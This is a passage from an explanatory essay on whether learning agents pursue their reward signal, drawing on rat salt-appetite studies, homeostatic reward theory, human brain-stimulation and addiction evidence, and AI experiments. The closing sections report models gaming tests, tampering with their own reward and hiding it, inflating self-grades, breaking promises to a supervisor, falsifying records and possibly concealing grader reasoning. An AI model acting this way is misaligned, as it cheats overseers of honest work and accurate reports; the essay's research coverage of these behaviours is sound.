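Past experience may explain a similar result in another experiment. Rats usually have to drink strong sugar water while thirsty before thirst makes them work harder for it, but they don't need that experience with very dilute sugar water. Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine suggested that this is because the dilute version tastes like plain water, which the rats had often drunk when thirsty. Byrnes doesn't think past experience is the most likely explanation of the salt result, but he wants someone to check.

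### A fixed rule applied to a learned prediction

In Byrnes's preferred explanation, learned predictors signal to the hypothalamus and brainstem what is about to happen to the body. The lever triggers the same prediction of salt before and after the injection, but an innate rule along the lines of "if the body is short of salt and salt is about to arrive, send positive valence" applies only after the injection.

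Why the rats nibble a useless lever is less clear. Byrnes suggests that positive valence encourages an animal to go ahead with whatever it is thinking about. This usually works in the wild, where salt arrives as a result of what the animal is doing. In this experiment, the rats happened to be paying attention to the lever.

Byrnes's theory also has to explain why rats often fail similar tests. Dickinson and Balleine trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. When the rats were thirsty instead of hungry, they didn't favour the lever unless they had previously drunk sugar water while thirsty. Byrnes thinks timing explains most of the difference. The salt lever stayed out for eight seconds and the squirt came as it withdrew, whereas Dickinson and Balleine's rats had to press, walk to a dispenser and push open a flap. He proposes that predictions about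 the body fade quickly with delays and extra steps, while predictions of valence extend much further ahead.

One of Balleine's own results supports this. Rats trained while hungry to press a lever for food kept pressing it when they were full, but they seldom took the last step of opening the flap to get the food.

Other experiments are harder to explain. In 1983 Dickinson and a colleague found that salt-hungry rats pressed a lever more even though salt water was several steps away. But they pressed just as much if the lever had previously given them plain water and the salt water had arrived independently of the lever. Byrnes infers that being in the cage made the rats expect salt, and that pressing the lever was an obvious outlet for their excitement. This explanation is plausible, though he came up with it after seeing the result.

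The salt rule favours the detected-condition reading over the signal reading because, like the hunger rule in Byrnes's account, it responds to what the animal expects its body to get. But a defender of the no-objective reading could also accept this account. Byrnes compares such rules to lines of business software that determine which form to attach for offices in Texas, and we can describe what such a line does without attributing a goal to it.

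If Byrnes's claim about timing is right, innate circuits also have limited influence on the woman's decision. Her operation is not until next month, so the circuits would have little to respond to, and her choice would depend mostly on what she had learned to value. In a 2026 update, Byrnes adds that some bodily predictions in humans reach further ahead than he had thought, so these circuits may influence her decision more than they would a rat's.

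In 2020 Byrnes also wrote that the genome was "trying" to install in rats the goal of eating salt when they are short of it, and had succeeded. A commenter objected that natural selection trained the genome only for inclusive genetic fitness, and that rats have no concept of fitness. This is correct, but it concerns evolution as the trainer. The success here is that the adult rat's wants match what its innate circuitry responds to, even in a situation the rat has never experienced.

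### Predicting the taste and then valuing it

In *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, Dayan and Berridge (2014) agree that a stored value can't explain the result. They argue that the lever must make the rat expect a particular taste, separately from how good or bad that taste has been. The rat's current bodily state then gives the taste a new value. This explains why only the salt lever became attractive, since salt hunger doesn't change the value of sugar.

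Dayan and Berridge don't know how the brain does this. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (2009) offers a formula in which a factor κ (kappa) represents bodily state, and one version adds log κ to the learned value. In a normal state κ is 1 and log κ is 0, so the value stays the same. If the learned value is −3 and salt hunger raises log κ to 5, the new value is 2. Dayan and Berridge say that the formula describes the change but doesn't explain the process behind it. The formula also doesn't explain why κ affects the salt lever and not the sugar lever, which they attribute to the expected taste.

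Dayan and Berridge call the process model-based because it uses a prediction of the outcome. Byrnes objects that the label combines two very different things, a learned model of what the lever predicts and an innate rule about what salt is worth. The objection is partly about words, but the distinction matters for identifying the circuit's objective, because only the innate rule belongs to the reward circuit. Dayan and Berridge themselves cite evidence that rats without a neocortex can still change their response to a salt cue when they need salt, so at least some of the process must take place in deeper structures.

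Their account fits the detected-condition reading fairly well, since the expected taste and the body's need determine the value. It counts against a simple version of the signal reading, in which rats pursue whatever has given them the most signal before, because the salt lever had a very poor record of doing so.

Dopamine's part in the change isn't clear. Robinson and Berridge examined the brains of other rats and found much more activity in the ventral tegmental area, where many dopamine neurons are, when the rats were both hungry for salt and exposed to the lever. But *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens, one of the main targets of those neurons, didn't change rats' appetite for salt. So even if dopamine responds to salt according to need, wanting salt may not require dopamine to act in the nucleus accumbens.

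### Reward as a return to balance

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, define reward by what it does for the body. Each quantity that the body regulates, such as sodium, glucose or temperature, has a set point h\* and a present level h. The animal's drive D is its overall distance from the set points:

D(H) = (|h₁\* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂\* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

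where H stands for all the present levels together, and n and m determine how strongly large deviations count. If an outcome changes the levels by K, its reward is the reduction in drive:

r = D(H) − D(H + K)

If we consider sodium alone, with a set point of 100 and n and m both equal to 1, the same squirt of salt water that adds 10 units can be either a punishment or a reward.

| Sodium before the squirt | Distance before | Distance after | Reward |
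|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 10 | −10 |
| 95 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 80 | 20 | 10 | 10 |

This formula explains why a salt-hungry rat likes the squirt. To explain why the rat approaches the lever before tasting anything, we also have to assume that it predicts the squirt and applies the formula to its prediction. A model-free learner with the same reward function would still value the lever at −10.

Keramati and Gutkin also prove that an animal that discounts the future gets the most reward by keeping its body as close as possible to the set points. Let D₀ be the starting distance and D₁, D₂ and so on the later ones. Adding up the rewards step by step gives

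total discounted reward = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The starting distance is fixed, so the only way to increase the total is to reduce the later distances. This removes an odd consequence of Turner's sugar circuit, which gave a reward maximiser a reason to stay hungry so that sweets would remain rewarding. Here, getting hungrier brings negative reward. If a fast takes someone from 0 to 20 units below her set point, she loses 20 units of reward on the way down and gains at most 20 when she eats. With discounting, the fast lowers her total reward because the loss comes first.

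The proof fits the detected-condition reading, in which the goal is a healthy body and reward is a way of reaching it, but it also fits the signal reading. If maximising reward and keeping the body healthy always favour the same choices, the animal could be maximising reward and staying healthy as a result. The two readings predict different choices only when the most rewarding option is not the best one for the body.

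Reward can differ from the actual change in an animal's internal state, because the animal can't wait for digestion before it learns. Keramati and Gutkin propose that the animal uses taste to estimate K, the effect food or water will have on its internal state, and that reward depends on this estimate. They use this to explain an experiment in which thirsty animals learned to peck a key that put water in their mouths, but not one that sent the same amount straight to their stomachs. Grove and colleagues' mice did learn from rehydration itself, so taste can't be the only source of the reward.

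On this theory, saccharin is rewarding because its taste leads the animal to overestimate how much it will benefit the body. Calling this an overestimate assumes the detected-condition reading, but the theory provides a standard for the term, because an estimate of what food will do to the body can be wrong. Keramati and Gutkin say their proof holds only if the estimates are right on average.

Duriez, Bergerot and colleagues (2023), in *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding*, applied the theory to lithium chloride, which tastes like table salt but contains no sodium. Rats that are short of sodium drink the two equally readily and release dopamine in response to both. Potassium chloride produces neither effect. The dopamine response to table salt shrinks as the rats consume more of it. The model reproduced these results,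 though Duriez and colleagues had first tuned its preferences to match those of real rats.

The most useful prediction from the simulations concerns rats that could drink only lithium chloride. The taste was rewarding at first, but because the rats' sodium levels didn't rise, their estimate of the drink's benefit fell close to zero and they mostly stopped drinking. If real rats behave in the same way, their brains use feedback from the body to correct at least some false signals, which would be good evidence for the detected-condition reading. The test would be difficult because lithium chloride makes rats ill, and they might stop drinking it for that reason.

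However, the theory doesn't prove that the brain contains a set point. Some physiologists think that body weight, for example, stays steady because opposing processes balance, as the level of a lake does when inflow equals outflow. Keramati and Gutkin reply that we can describe any such system as if it had a set point. That is mathematically convenient, but it means the formula would also fit a body in which, as the no-objective reading holds, nothing represents a target.

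To explain why people overeat very tasty food, Keramati and Gutkin add an extra term T to the reward, which doesn't depend on need:

r = D(H) − D(H + K) + T

Their simulated animals then settle above the set point. An electrode would be an extreme case, with no effect on the body's levels and a very large T. The correction that Duriez and colleagues predict for lithium wouldn't help, because it lowers the animal's estimate of K, and the electrode's reward doesn't depend on that estimate.

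## What people do when they can trigger reward directly

Almost nobody has had the chance to refuse a pleasure electrode, because no clinic sells them. This makes it hard to test directly Pope's claim that people don't wirehead, which nobody in the 2022 thread disputed. The closest evidence comes from patients who received brain electrodes for other reasons, people who have taken addictive drugs, and surveys about hypothetical machines.

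### Robert Heath's patients

Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University in New Orleans, began implanting electrodes in patients in 1950. Most of the patients came from the back wards of state mental hospitals, according to Scientific American's *Bizarre Brain-Implant Experiment Sought to “Cure” Homosexuality*. His best-known subject, whom he called B-19, was a 24-year-old man with epilepsy and depression. Heath gave him a button that stimulated his septal region, as Olds and Milner had done with rats. B-19 pressed it 1,200 times in one three-hour session, and 1,500 and 900 times in two others. He reported pleasure, alertness, warmth and sexual arousal, and he protested each time the researchers took the button away. Because they always took it away, we don't know whether he would have gone on for days or got bored.

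Heath's work involved serious abuses. B-19 was in police custody for possessing marijuana when he agreed to take part, so he was hardly free to refuse. He was also gay, and Heath tried to make him heterosexual by stimulating his brain while he had sex with a prostitute Heath had paid $50. In 1963 Heath's group published an experiment on a 35-year-old man with electrodes in eight brain structures. *When “altering brain function” becomes “mind control”* (Koivuniemi and Otto, 2014) points out that the researchers called this man "clearly nonnormal" and never said that he had consented or understood the purpose. *The Tulane electrical brain stimulation program* (Baumeister, 2000) recounts that for almost twenty years nearly everyone who wrote about the programme praised it.

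The abuses also make the results less trustworthy. Patients who depended on Heath for their care had reason to tell him what he wanted to hear. The neuropsychologist Elliot Valenstein, who had studied self-stimulation in rats, accused him of working without proper controls and "reading what he wanted into the data".

Even if we accept Heath's reports, we can't tell from his patients' pressing how much pleasure they felt. In *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man* (1963), he concluded from two patients that people will press at high rates for reasons other than pleasure. One of them kept pressing a button, even though it irritated him, because it seemed about to bring back a memory. HedWeb's *Toward a Psychocivilized Society* describes a man with narcolepsy who carried a stimulator for 17 weeks and used the septal button most. It made him feel "good", as if he were approaching orgasm,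 but he could never reach it and often felt impatient and anxious. The button also greatly relieved his sleepiness, which could explain why he pressed it.

Heath reported sexual arousal but no orgasms in 54 patients who received septal stimulation. *Bilateral cortical representation of orgasmic ecstasy localized by depth electrodes* notes that researchers still disagree about whether such stimulation produces pleasure or only a craving for more stimulation.

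### Compulsive pressing and modern implants

The patient who came closest to the popular picture of wireheading was a 48-year-old woman with chronic pain. Her doctors had put an electrode in her thalamus and given her a dial to control it. *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986) reported that the stimulation caused erotic sensations and she began to use it compulsively. According to an extract from the case report quoted in Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008), at the worst times she stimulated herself all day and neglected her family and personal hygiene. She developed a chronic sore on the finger she used to turn the dial, and tampered with the device to get more current. She carried on even though the stimulation sometimes disturbed her heart rhythm.

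At times she also begged for someone to limit her access to the stimulator, then soon demanded it back. If she had wanted only to maximise stimulation, she would have had no obvious reason to ask for limits. It seems simpler to suppose that the stimulation conflicted with other things she cared about than that she expected failing health to leave her with less stimulation overall.

Her electrode was in a part of the thalamus that relays touch, so we can't assume it activated an innate reward circuit directly. It may have worked more like electrical stimulation of the taste buds, which produces a false sensation that the circuit then responds to. Doctors are much more likely to write up a patient who can't stop than one who ignores the dial, so her case shows that compulsive stimulation is possible but not how common it is.

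Surgeons now implant brain electrodes to treat Parkinson's disease, obsessive-compulsive disorder and sometimes depression. Doctors usually choose the settings, so few of these patients can stimulate themselves freely, but many can say what they felt and whether they wanted more.

Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?* describes a 33-year-old German man with severe anxiety and obsessive-compulsive disorder who had electrodes in his nucleus accumbens. A neurologist tried different voltages and asked him to rate his happiness and anxiety out of ten. At 1 volt his happiness was about 2 and his anxiety 8. At 4 volts his happiness was 10 and he felt no anxiety. He didn't enjoy the highest setting, 5 volts, the most. He said the feeling was "fantastic but a bit too much", and his anxiety rose to 7. They settled on 3 volts. The next day he asked to be a "little happier" for the coming weeks,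 and the neurologist refused.

Other patients' reactions also vary. *Effects of Deep Brain Stimulation on the Lived Experience of Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder* describes interviews with 18 patients, seven of whom had short periods of unusually high spirits after a change of settings. Most of the seven enjoyed these periods and wished they had lasted longer, but two found their own energy a bit too much. *Self-stimulatory behavior associated with deep brain stimulation in Parkinson's disease* (Morgan et al., 2006) describes a man who learned to produce "morphine-like" euphoria by switching his stimulator off and on.

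*Elevated Mood Induced by Subthalamic Nucleus Deep Brain Stimulation* (Coutinho, Johnson and colleagues, 2024) describes a 73-year-old man with Parkinson's disease whose new stimulator settings made him ecstatic and impulsive. He grabbed a waitress, and said he was doing things he "wanted to do but also did not want to ...". He went to another neurologist, who changed the settings. Coutinho and colleagues put the rate of elevated mood after this kind of implant at about 4 to 15 per cent.

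Specialists disagree about what would happen if more people had electrodes in their reward systems. Helen Mayberg, a neurologist who pioneered brain stimulation for depression, told Nautilus that such patients would end up demanding "more and more current". Thomas Schläpfer, a psychiatrist who treats depression by stimulating a major reward pathway, said the worst reaction he had seen to too much current was a tingling, as if from too much coffee. In *A longitudinal study on deep brain stimulation of the medial forebrain bundle*, another small trial of stimulating the same pathway, patients who responded to treatment reported an immediate increase in energy and motivation, which sounds more like wanting to do things than like bliss.

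Stimulating the reward system can even reduce a craving. *Rewiring reward in addiction* (Levin-Carrion, Riestra and colleagues, 2026) reviews attempts to treat addiction by stimulating the nucleus accumbens. In the only randomised trial, of 12 patients with severe alcohol addiction, the share of days without drinking rose from 28 per cent before treatment to 74 per cent after 18 months. Yet when surgeons tested electrodes in the accumbens and amygdala of 61 heroin users, the current could produce euphoria like heroin's. The surgeon's offer to the woman is therefore vaguer than it sounds, because an electrode might give her pleasure, make her restless or reduce her desire for something else, depending on the site and the settings.

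### How many drug users become dependent

Far more people have used drugs than electrodes to trigger reward. James Anthony and colleagues (1994) used an American survey from the early 1990s to count how many users of each drug had become dependent by the time of the interview. Catalina Lopez-Quintero and colleagues (2011) used a larger survey from the early 2000s to estimate how many users would eventually become dependent.

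| Drug | Dependent by the interview (1994 study) | Eventually dependent (2011 study) |
|---|---|---|
| Nicotine | 32% | 68% |
| Heroin | 23% | Not estimated |
| Cocaine | 17% | 21% |
| Alcohol | 15% | 23% |

The two nicotine figures differ so much partly because the later survey left out most people who had only tried a few cigarettes. Kevin Vowles and colleagues (2015) found average addiction rates of 8 to 12 per cent among people prescribed opioids for chronic pain. More recent figures usually cover current users, who are more likely to have a problem than people who once tried the drug. In the American government's 2022 survey, about 5.3 million people had used cocaine in the past year, and about 1.4 million, roughly a quarter as many, had a cocaine use disorder.

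Most people who try cocaine, heroin or alcohol don't become dependent. This doesn't show that they lack a goal of maximising their reward signals, because someone with that goal might still avoid drugs. Suppose that life without a drug would bring a person 30 units of reward a year for 40 years. With the drug, they would get 60 a year for five years, then 10 a year for the other 35 as their health and friendships suffered. The drug would bring 650 units in total, compared with 1,200 without it, so they should turn it down. But if they value each year's reward at 0.8 times the previous year's, the drug is worth about 218 units and life without it about 150, so they should take it. The same goal can therefore lead to either choice, and most drug users also have to think about money, the law and how they will feel the next day.

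The fact that a minority become dependent doesn't prove that people want the signal either, because all four readings allow reward to train a habit. Robinson and Berridge (2026), in *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?*, argue that repeated use makes the dopamine systems of some vulnerable people overreact to drugs and their cues. These people can relapse after sincerely deciding to stop, even when they are no longer in withdrawal and don't expect to enjoy the drug much. Others may quit fairly easily once withdrawal is over. Nicotine has the highest rate in the table, although few smokers would call a cigarette their most intense pleasure. It is cheap and legal, and a smoker takes hundreds of small doses a day, so the number of opportunities to learn the habit may matter more than the size of each reward.

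The sociologist Lee Robins followed American soldiers who had used heroin and other narcotics in Vietnam. About a fifth of the enlisted men had become addicted there, but only about 12 per cent of those became addicted again within three years of coming home. They knew how the drugs felt and could have found them in America. But coming home also changed the cues for drug use, the price of the drugs and the alternatives to them, so we can't tell whether the men had stopped wanting the reward signal or just found it harder to get.

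### Machines for pleasant experience

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give you any experiences you liked, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, while you floated in a tank believing they were real. Nozick thought most of us would refuse to plug in, and concluded that we care about more than how our lives feel from the inside.

Felipe De Brigard (2010) suspected that people refused the machine because they preferred the life they already had. He told students that they had been in such a machine all along and asked whether they wanted to stay. Dan Weijers (2014) gave one group the original choice and asked another what would be best for a stranger who had unknowingly spent about half his life in the machine. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) compared the machine with pills, including one that gave pleasant experiences and one that improved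 people's abilities.

| Study | Choice | Chose the machine or pill |
|---|---|---|
| Weijers | Plug in | 16% |
| Hindriks and Douven | Plug in | 29% |
| Hindriks and Douven | Take the experience pill | 53% |
| Hindriks and Douven | Take the ability pill | 89% |
| Weijers | The stranger should choose the machine | 55% |
| De Brigard | Stay in, told nothing about real life | 46% |
| De Brigard | Stay in, real life is in prison | 87% |
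| De Brigard | Stay in, real life is as a rich artist | 50% |

Status-quo bias, a preference for things as they are, seems to explain a good part of the refusals, since many more people would stay in the machine than would enter it. But it can't explain all of them, because about half of De Brigard's students would leave the only life they had known for one they'd been told nothing about. We can't measure the bias exactly, because the studies used different people and stories. Professional philosophers are no keener on the machine than the public. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, 13 per cent said they would enter and 77 per cent said they wouldn't.

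These surveys are weak evidence about whether people would want electrodes. Nozick's machine gives the brain simulated sights, sounds and tastes, and the reward circuits respond as they would in ordinary life. A simulated lollipop is therefore more like stimulating the taste buds than putting an electrode in the sugar circuit. The machine also needn't produce much reward. Someone who used it to experience writing a great novel might choose years of struggle, and could reasonably want that but not a button that gave her a strong reward signal and nothing to do. Other people might refuse the machine but accept a weak electrode because they could keep their real friends. And since wanting and liking can occur separately, a machine that guarantees pleasant experiences doesn't guarantee that any particular signal will be strong.

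### Why someone might refuse

The simplest explanation for the woman's refusal is that she has never tried the electrode, so it has never rewarded her. The credit-assignment explanation adds the claim that her past rewards strengthened her desires for things she noticed, such as sweets and friends, and not for the signal itself. Pope's more ambitious explanation is that the circuits behind our values protect themselves from disuse.

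The appeal of the ability pill fits Pope's account, since the pill would let people keep acting on their existing values, but a pill that helps you do what you already want is attractive on any account. A better test would be to offer people one safe press of the electrode's button, together with a drug that stopped the brain learning from it, and ask how much money they'd want for accepting. People who merely lacked a desire for the electrode should accept a few pounds, and so should people who had refused because they foresaw that it would change them, provided they trusted the drug. If people still demanded a fortune, that would be evidence that something was actively steering them away, as Pope suggests. But they might just dislike the idea of brain surgery, so the researchers would need to recruit patients who already had electrodes for medical reasons.

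People with addictions provide another test, because they have tried the reward and many of them want to stop wanting it. Levin-Carrion and colleagues describe patients who had electrodes implanted to reduce their cravings, and others who let surgeons destroy part of the nucleus accumbens, although families and institutions can pressure people to consent. The simplest explanation can't account for this wish to stop. Pope can explain it as older values resisting the drug's influence. But by his reasoning, the circuits that seek the drug should also resist change, and they get far more use. As someone neglects her work and family, the circuits behind those values should weaken, and her wish to stop should fade.

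If the wish comes instead from desires that past rewards created, it could last as long as the thought of her children still moved her, even if she had neglected them. Researchers could test this by following drug users for several years and recording how much time they gave to other pursuits and how strongly they wanted to quit. They would have to account for the damage the drug had done, which gives people new reasons to stop. Portenoy and colleagues' patient still asked for limits despite neglecting her family, which is weak evidence against Pope's view.

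Those who think people do pursue the signal could also argue that addicts want to quit because they expect more reward overall without the drug. To test this, we'd have to remove the harms and see whether addicts still wanted to quit. Swiss clinics have partly done this since 1994 by giving some dependent patients a legal supply of pure heroin. Some of those patients later leave to try living without it, but they may do so because they are tired of going to the clinic every day.

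## Tests on artificial agents whose reward is known

We can only infer what a person's reward circuits respond to, and people disagree about what the circuits are for. A programmer writes an artificial agent's reward function, so researchers can train the agent on a known reward, then change its surroundings and see what it pursues.

Such experiments can test general claims about reward. One example is enough to show that learning from a reward signal can produce an agent that pursues the signal, or that it doesn't always do so. But the experiments can't show which kind of learner a person is. Brains may learn by different rules, and language models, unlike babies, have read a great deal about reward before anyone rewards them. The experiments also can't settle what a brain circuit's objective is, because nobody chose one for the brain as programmers do when they train an artificial agent.

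### Agents that run past the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on a simple video game called CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin, which is worth 10 points and is the only source of reward. In training, the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent still got skilfully to the right-hand end and generally ignored the coin.

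The agent did pick up many coins by accident. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper about the same game, reports that an agent trained this way got the coin in 59.13 per cent of the test levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. The trained agent didn't seek out the coin and carried on past it, so the small difference could come from its skill at staying alive.

The problem is fairly easy to fix. Langosco and colleagues found that agents did much better if just 2 per cent of the training levels had randomly placed coins. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues trained an agent on levels where coins appeared only in the last fifth, and it learned to find them anywhere.

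Langosco and colleagues also ran an experiment similar to the imaginary maze with the red doors. They rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow line, then let it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time.

Another of the experiments counts against the idea that the CoinRun agent wanted reward and was just wrong about where it came from. That idea resembles Cohen's claim that a chess program believes reward comes from winning. One part of the agent's network, the critic, learns to estimate future reward, while another part, the actor, chooses the moves. The critic's estimate was highest near the wall at the end of the level, and a visible coin made no clear difference to it. When the researchers made the wall passable, the agent went straight through all 114 times it reached the wall, leaving the place where its critic predicted the most reward.

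The actor's choices can differ from those the critic estimates to be most rewarding, because the training algorithm uses the critic to train the actor, but the actor doesn't use the critic's estimates when choosing a move. This is a problem for Collman's idea that people do whatever seems most rewarding in the moment. If brains divide the work in a similar way, a person could also choose something other than what she estimates to be most rewarding.

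We can't use CoinRun to test whether an agent would wirehead, because no move in the game produces the reward without the coin. That test requires agents that can affect the reward signal itself.

### Gaming a task and wanting the reward

Language models have often cheated at the tasks their developers set, which many people call "reward hacking". Some readers thought this refuted Turner's 2022 claim that trained agents seldom pursue reward. He replied in *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target* (2025) that "reward hacking" covers two kinds of behaviour. In reward optimisation, an AI tries to increase the reward signal for its own sake, for example by rewriting the program that calculates it. In specification gaming, it finds an unintended way to produce work that scores well. For example, a coding model might write the expected answer to each test into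 its program instead of computing it.

A child who drinks diet cola activates the circuit that responds to sugar without consuming any, but this doesn't mean she wants an electrode to stimulate that circuit directly. Similarly, training has strengthened whatever made the coding model's tests pass, and the model may aim to pass tests without aiming for the reward score that follows.

Turner says that the behaviour observed so far is "basically pure specification gaming". He is right that cheating on a test doesn't establish that a model wants reward, but it doesn't rule that out, because a model that wanted reward would also cheat if it expected cheating to score well. Turner admits that nobody knows how to test reliably why an AI did something. Even a model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" might be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or repeating how people write about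 AIs. It might also want the reward, either as a means to something else or for its own sake.

Turner's main evidence is *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), an experiment in which Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on exploitable tasks, then tested whether the models would tamper with their own reward. Turner says they did so in just 8 of 33,000 trials. *Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure* (2026) gives a count of 45 in 32,768, including seven in which a model tried to hide what it had done. Turner's figure is close to the number of hidden cases, so he may have mistaken that number for the total.

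The higher count, 45, is still only about 1 trial in 730. That low rate fits Turner's view that these models had little tendency to pursue the signal, although a model with reward as its goal might also have failed to notice the opportunity or predicted bad consequences from tampering. The 45 cases do show that training on easier kinds of cheating can occasionally lead to tampering.

### Agents that can set their own reward

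*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, made the signal much easier to reach. It begins with a proof. Suppose that rewards run from 0 to 1, that honest work brings an average reward of at most r, which is less than 1, and that the agent can always cheat by taking an action that sets the measured reward to 1. With a discount factor of γ, cheating forever is worth 1/(1 − γ). Working honestly once and then cheating forever is worth at most r + γ/(1 − γ), which is lower by at least 1 − r, so an agent with the optimal policy never works honestly. For example, if γ is 0.9 and r is 0.8, cheating forever is worth 10, and working honestly once first is worth at most 9.8.

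Like Turner's remark to Collman, this holds for the optimal policy, but a real learner might behave differently. Africa and Ting therefore trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to judge whether film reviews were positive, do single-digit arithmetic and summarise news articles in one sentence. They used three arrangements. The table gives approximate results for the summaries, where "accuracy" means overlap with a reference summary.

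| Arrangement | What determined the reward | Result for summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Control | An outside score | Reward and accuracy both about 0.20 |
| Honest | An outside score, though the model also graded itself | Its grades were about 0.55 above its accuracy |
| Self-grade | The model's own grade | Reward about 0.95, accuracy about 0.05 |

In the self-grade arrangement, grades for summaries exceeded accuracy by as much as 0.92. The models in the honest arrangement were also overconfident, so the link between grade and reward accounts for only about 0.37 of the gap. Inflation was much smaller for film reviews, at about 0.20, perhaps because the right answer is clearer.

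These models learned to produce the reward signal directly, and one of them mostly abandoned the task. I don't think this shows that they preferred reward to the task, because a model could have written a good summary and also given itself full marks. Its reward didn't depend on the summary, so its training didn't reward writing a better one. In arithmetic, Mistral-7B inflated its grades but still got about 75 per cent of the answers right.

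Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, built agents that were closer to an animal with an electrode in its brain. The agents had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. They also had three simulated needs, for new views, picking things up and opening doors. These needs grew over time, and relieving them earned the agents a reward, as in Keramati and Gutkin's theory. Some agents had an extra action that set all three needs to zero.

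The drive is the sum of the squares of three needs. Each need starts at 0.5, so the drive starts at 3 × 0.25 = 0.75, and an agent can never earn more than 0.75 from relieving it. Reaching the goal quickly adds almost 1. The best plan is therefore to reset the needs once or twice and still finish the task. This plan was worth at least 1.46 in every layout that Metoyer checked.

The agents didn't learn this plan. They learned the task in 71 of 80 training runs without the reset action, but in only 2 of 80 with it. In a second game, they learned the task in all 20 runs without the reset action and in none of the 20 with it. The agents with the reset action kept their needs low and earned about 0.7, less than half of what they could have earned.

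Unlike rats that press a lever all day, the agents kept choosing almost at random, and under some settings they pressed the reset less often than chance. Metoyer had expected them to learn the task and then stop doing it, but most never learned it, probably because even occasional resets kept their need low, so they got little reward for picking up the key or opening the door. When each reset carried a penalty of 0.1, they learned the task in all 20 runs.

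Metoyer makes no claim about evolved rewards. The agents had the reset from the start, so their behaviour doesn't show what would happen to a woman who already has friends and interests. But the result is a good reason to avoid two common inferences: that an agent that interferes with its own reward must be maximising it, and that an action is harmless if the reward it can bring is limited.

### Models that act on what they think earns reward

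More recently, researchers have tried to distinguish seeking reward from seeking to complete the task. In the 2026 LessWrong post *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, they told a model directly to output one kind of number, while a hint in the prompt suggested that the other kind would earn reward. They tested copies of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run meant to improve its abilities. Later copies followed the hint more often. They also followed it when its label was "score" or "grade", but not when it was "cost" or "loss", so they weren't just following any odd detail in the prompt.

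A model might still treat such a hint as a clue to what the user really wants. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) from Apollo Research and OpenAI dealt with this by changing what models believed. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and memos, in which the automatic grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders want honesty. They trained another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. The documents described only what the grader and the leaders wanted, not how AIs behave.

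Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish a coding task only by using it. The table shows how often copies from early and late in o3's training broke that promise.

| Stage of training | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

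The late model usually kept its promise when it believed the grader wanted honesty, even though it also believed OpenAI's leaders wanted the task finished. The grader's influence also grew over training in tests of harmless coding habits, such as which quotation marks to use. When the conflict was between users, OpenAI's leaders and European law, with no grader involved, the differences changed comparatively little.

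Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained in a way that taught them to cheat by altering the tests for their code. On one coding habit, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 86 percentage points in the first cheating model, compared with 33 in the original. In the second, it was 15 points, compared with 2. These results complicate Turner's distinction between specification gaming and reward optimisation. The two differ, but training that rewards specification gaming seems to make models more responsive to the grader's preferences, which is at least a step towards reward optimisation.

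The increase over training was measured in only one run of one model, before any safety training, and most of the tasks were short. The method also can't show whether a model wants the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its goals. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that "reward-seeker" is too narrow a category, since a model might instead want its actions reinforced or want developers to deploy it.

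Reading a model's reasoning doesn't settle whether it is pursuing reward. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that o3 reasoned more and more about rewards and graders during the same kind of training. In one test that tempted the model to falsify records, such reasoning appeared in 54.9 per cent of samples late in this training, but in only 2.7 per cent by the time OpenAI released the model. Falsification and other misaligned actions fell from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent. The model may have come to behave well for good reasons, or it may have stopped writing down its reasoning about graders.

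Højmark and colleagues also cite a June 2026 Anthropic report on a newer model, Claude Fable 5, whose unspoken reasoning about graders increased over training. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward. The representation was therefore helping the model to score well, but it could do that without being a desire for reward.

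Agents seem much more likely to pursue their reward signal when they can see it. In *Greed Is Learned*, Che and Wu (2026) trained models in a simulated world where some could see a display of their own payoff. Those models learned to chase the displayed payoff in new settings, at the expense of the real task, and followed it wherever the researchers moved it. When the display rewarded unsafe actions, they gave up safe actions that they otherwise always took. Models that had never seen the display stayed honest.

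This is roughly what we would expect from Byrnes's argument about a visible reward button. The models learned to pursue a noticeable cue that accompanied reward, and when the researchers changed the display, the models followed the display.

### Turner's reassessment and the contrast with children

Turner still holds that reward is not by definition an agent's goal, and that reward functions in realistic settings don't represent goals. He also still expects that training won't produce agents whose main aim is the reward signal. But in his 2025 essay, he gives three reasons why he now thinks such agents are more likely than he did in 2022.

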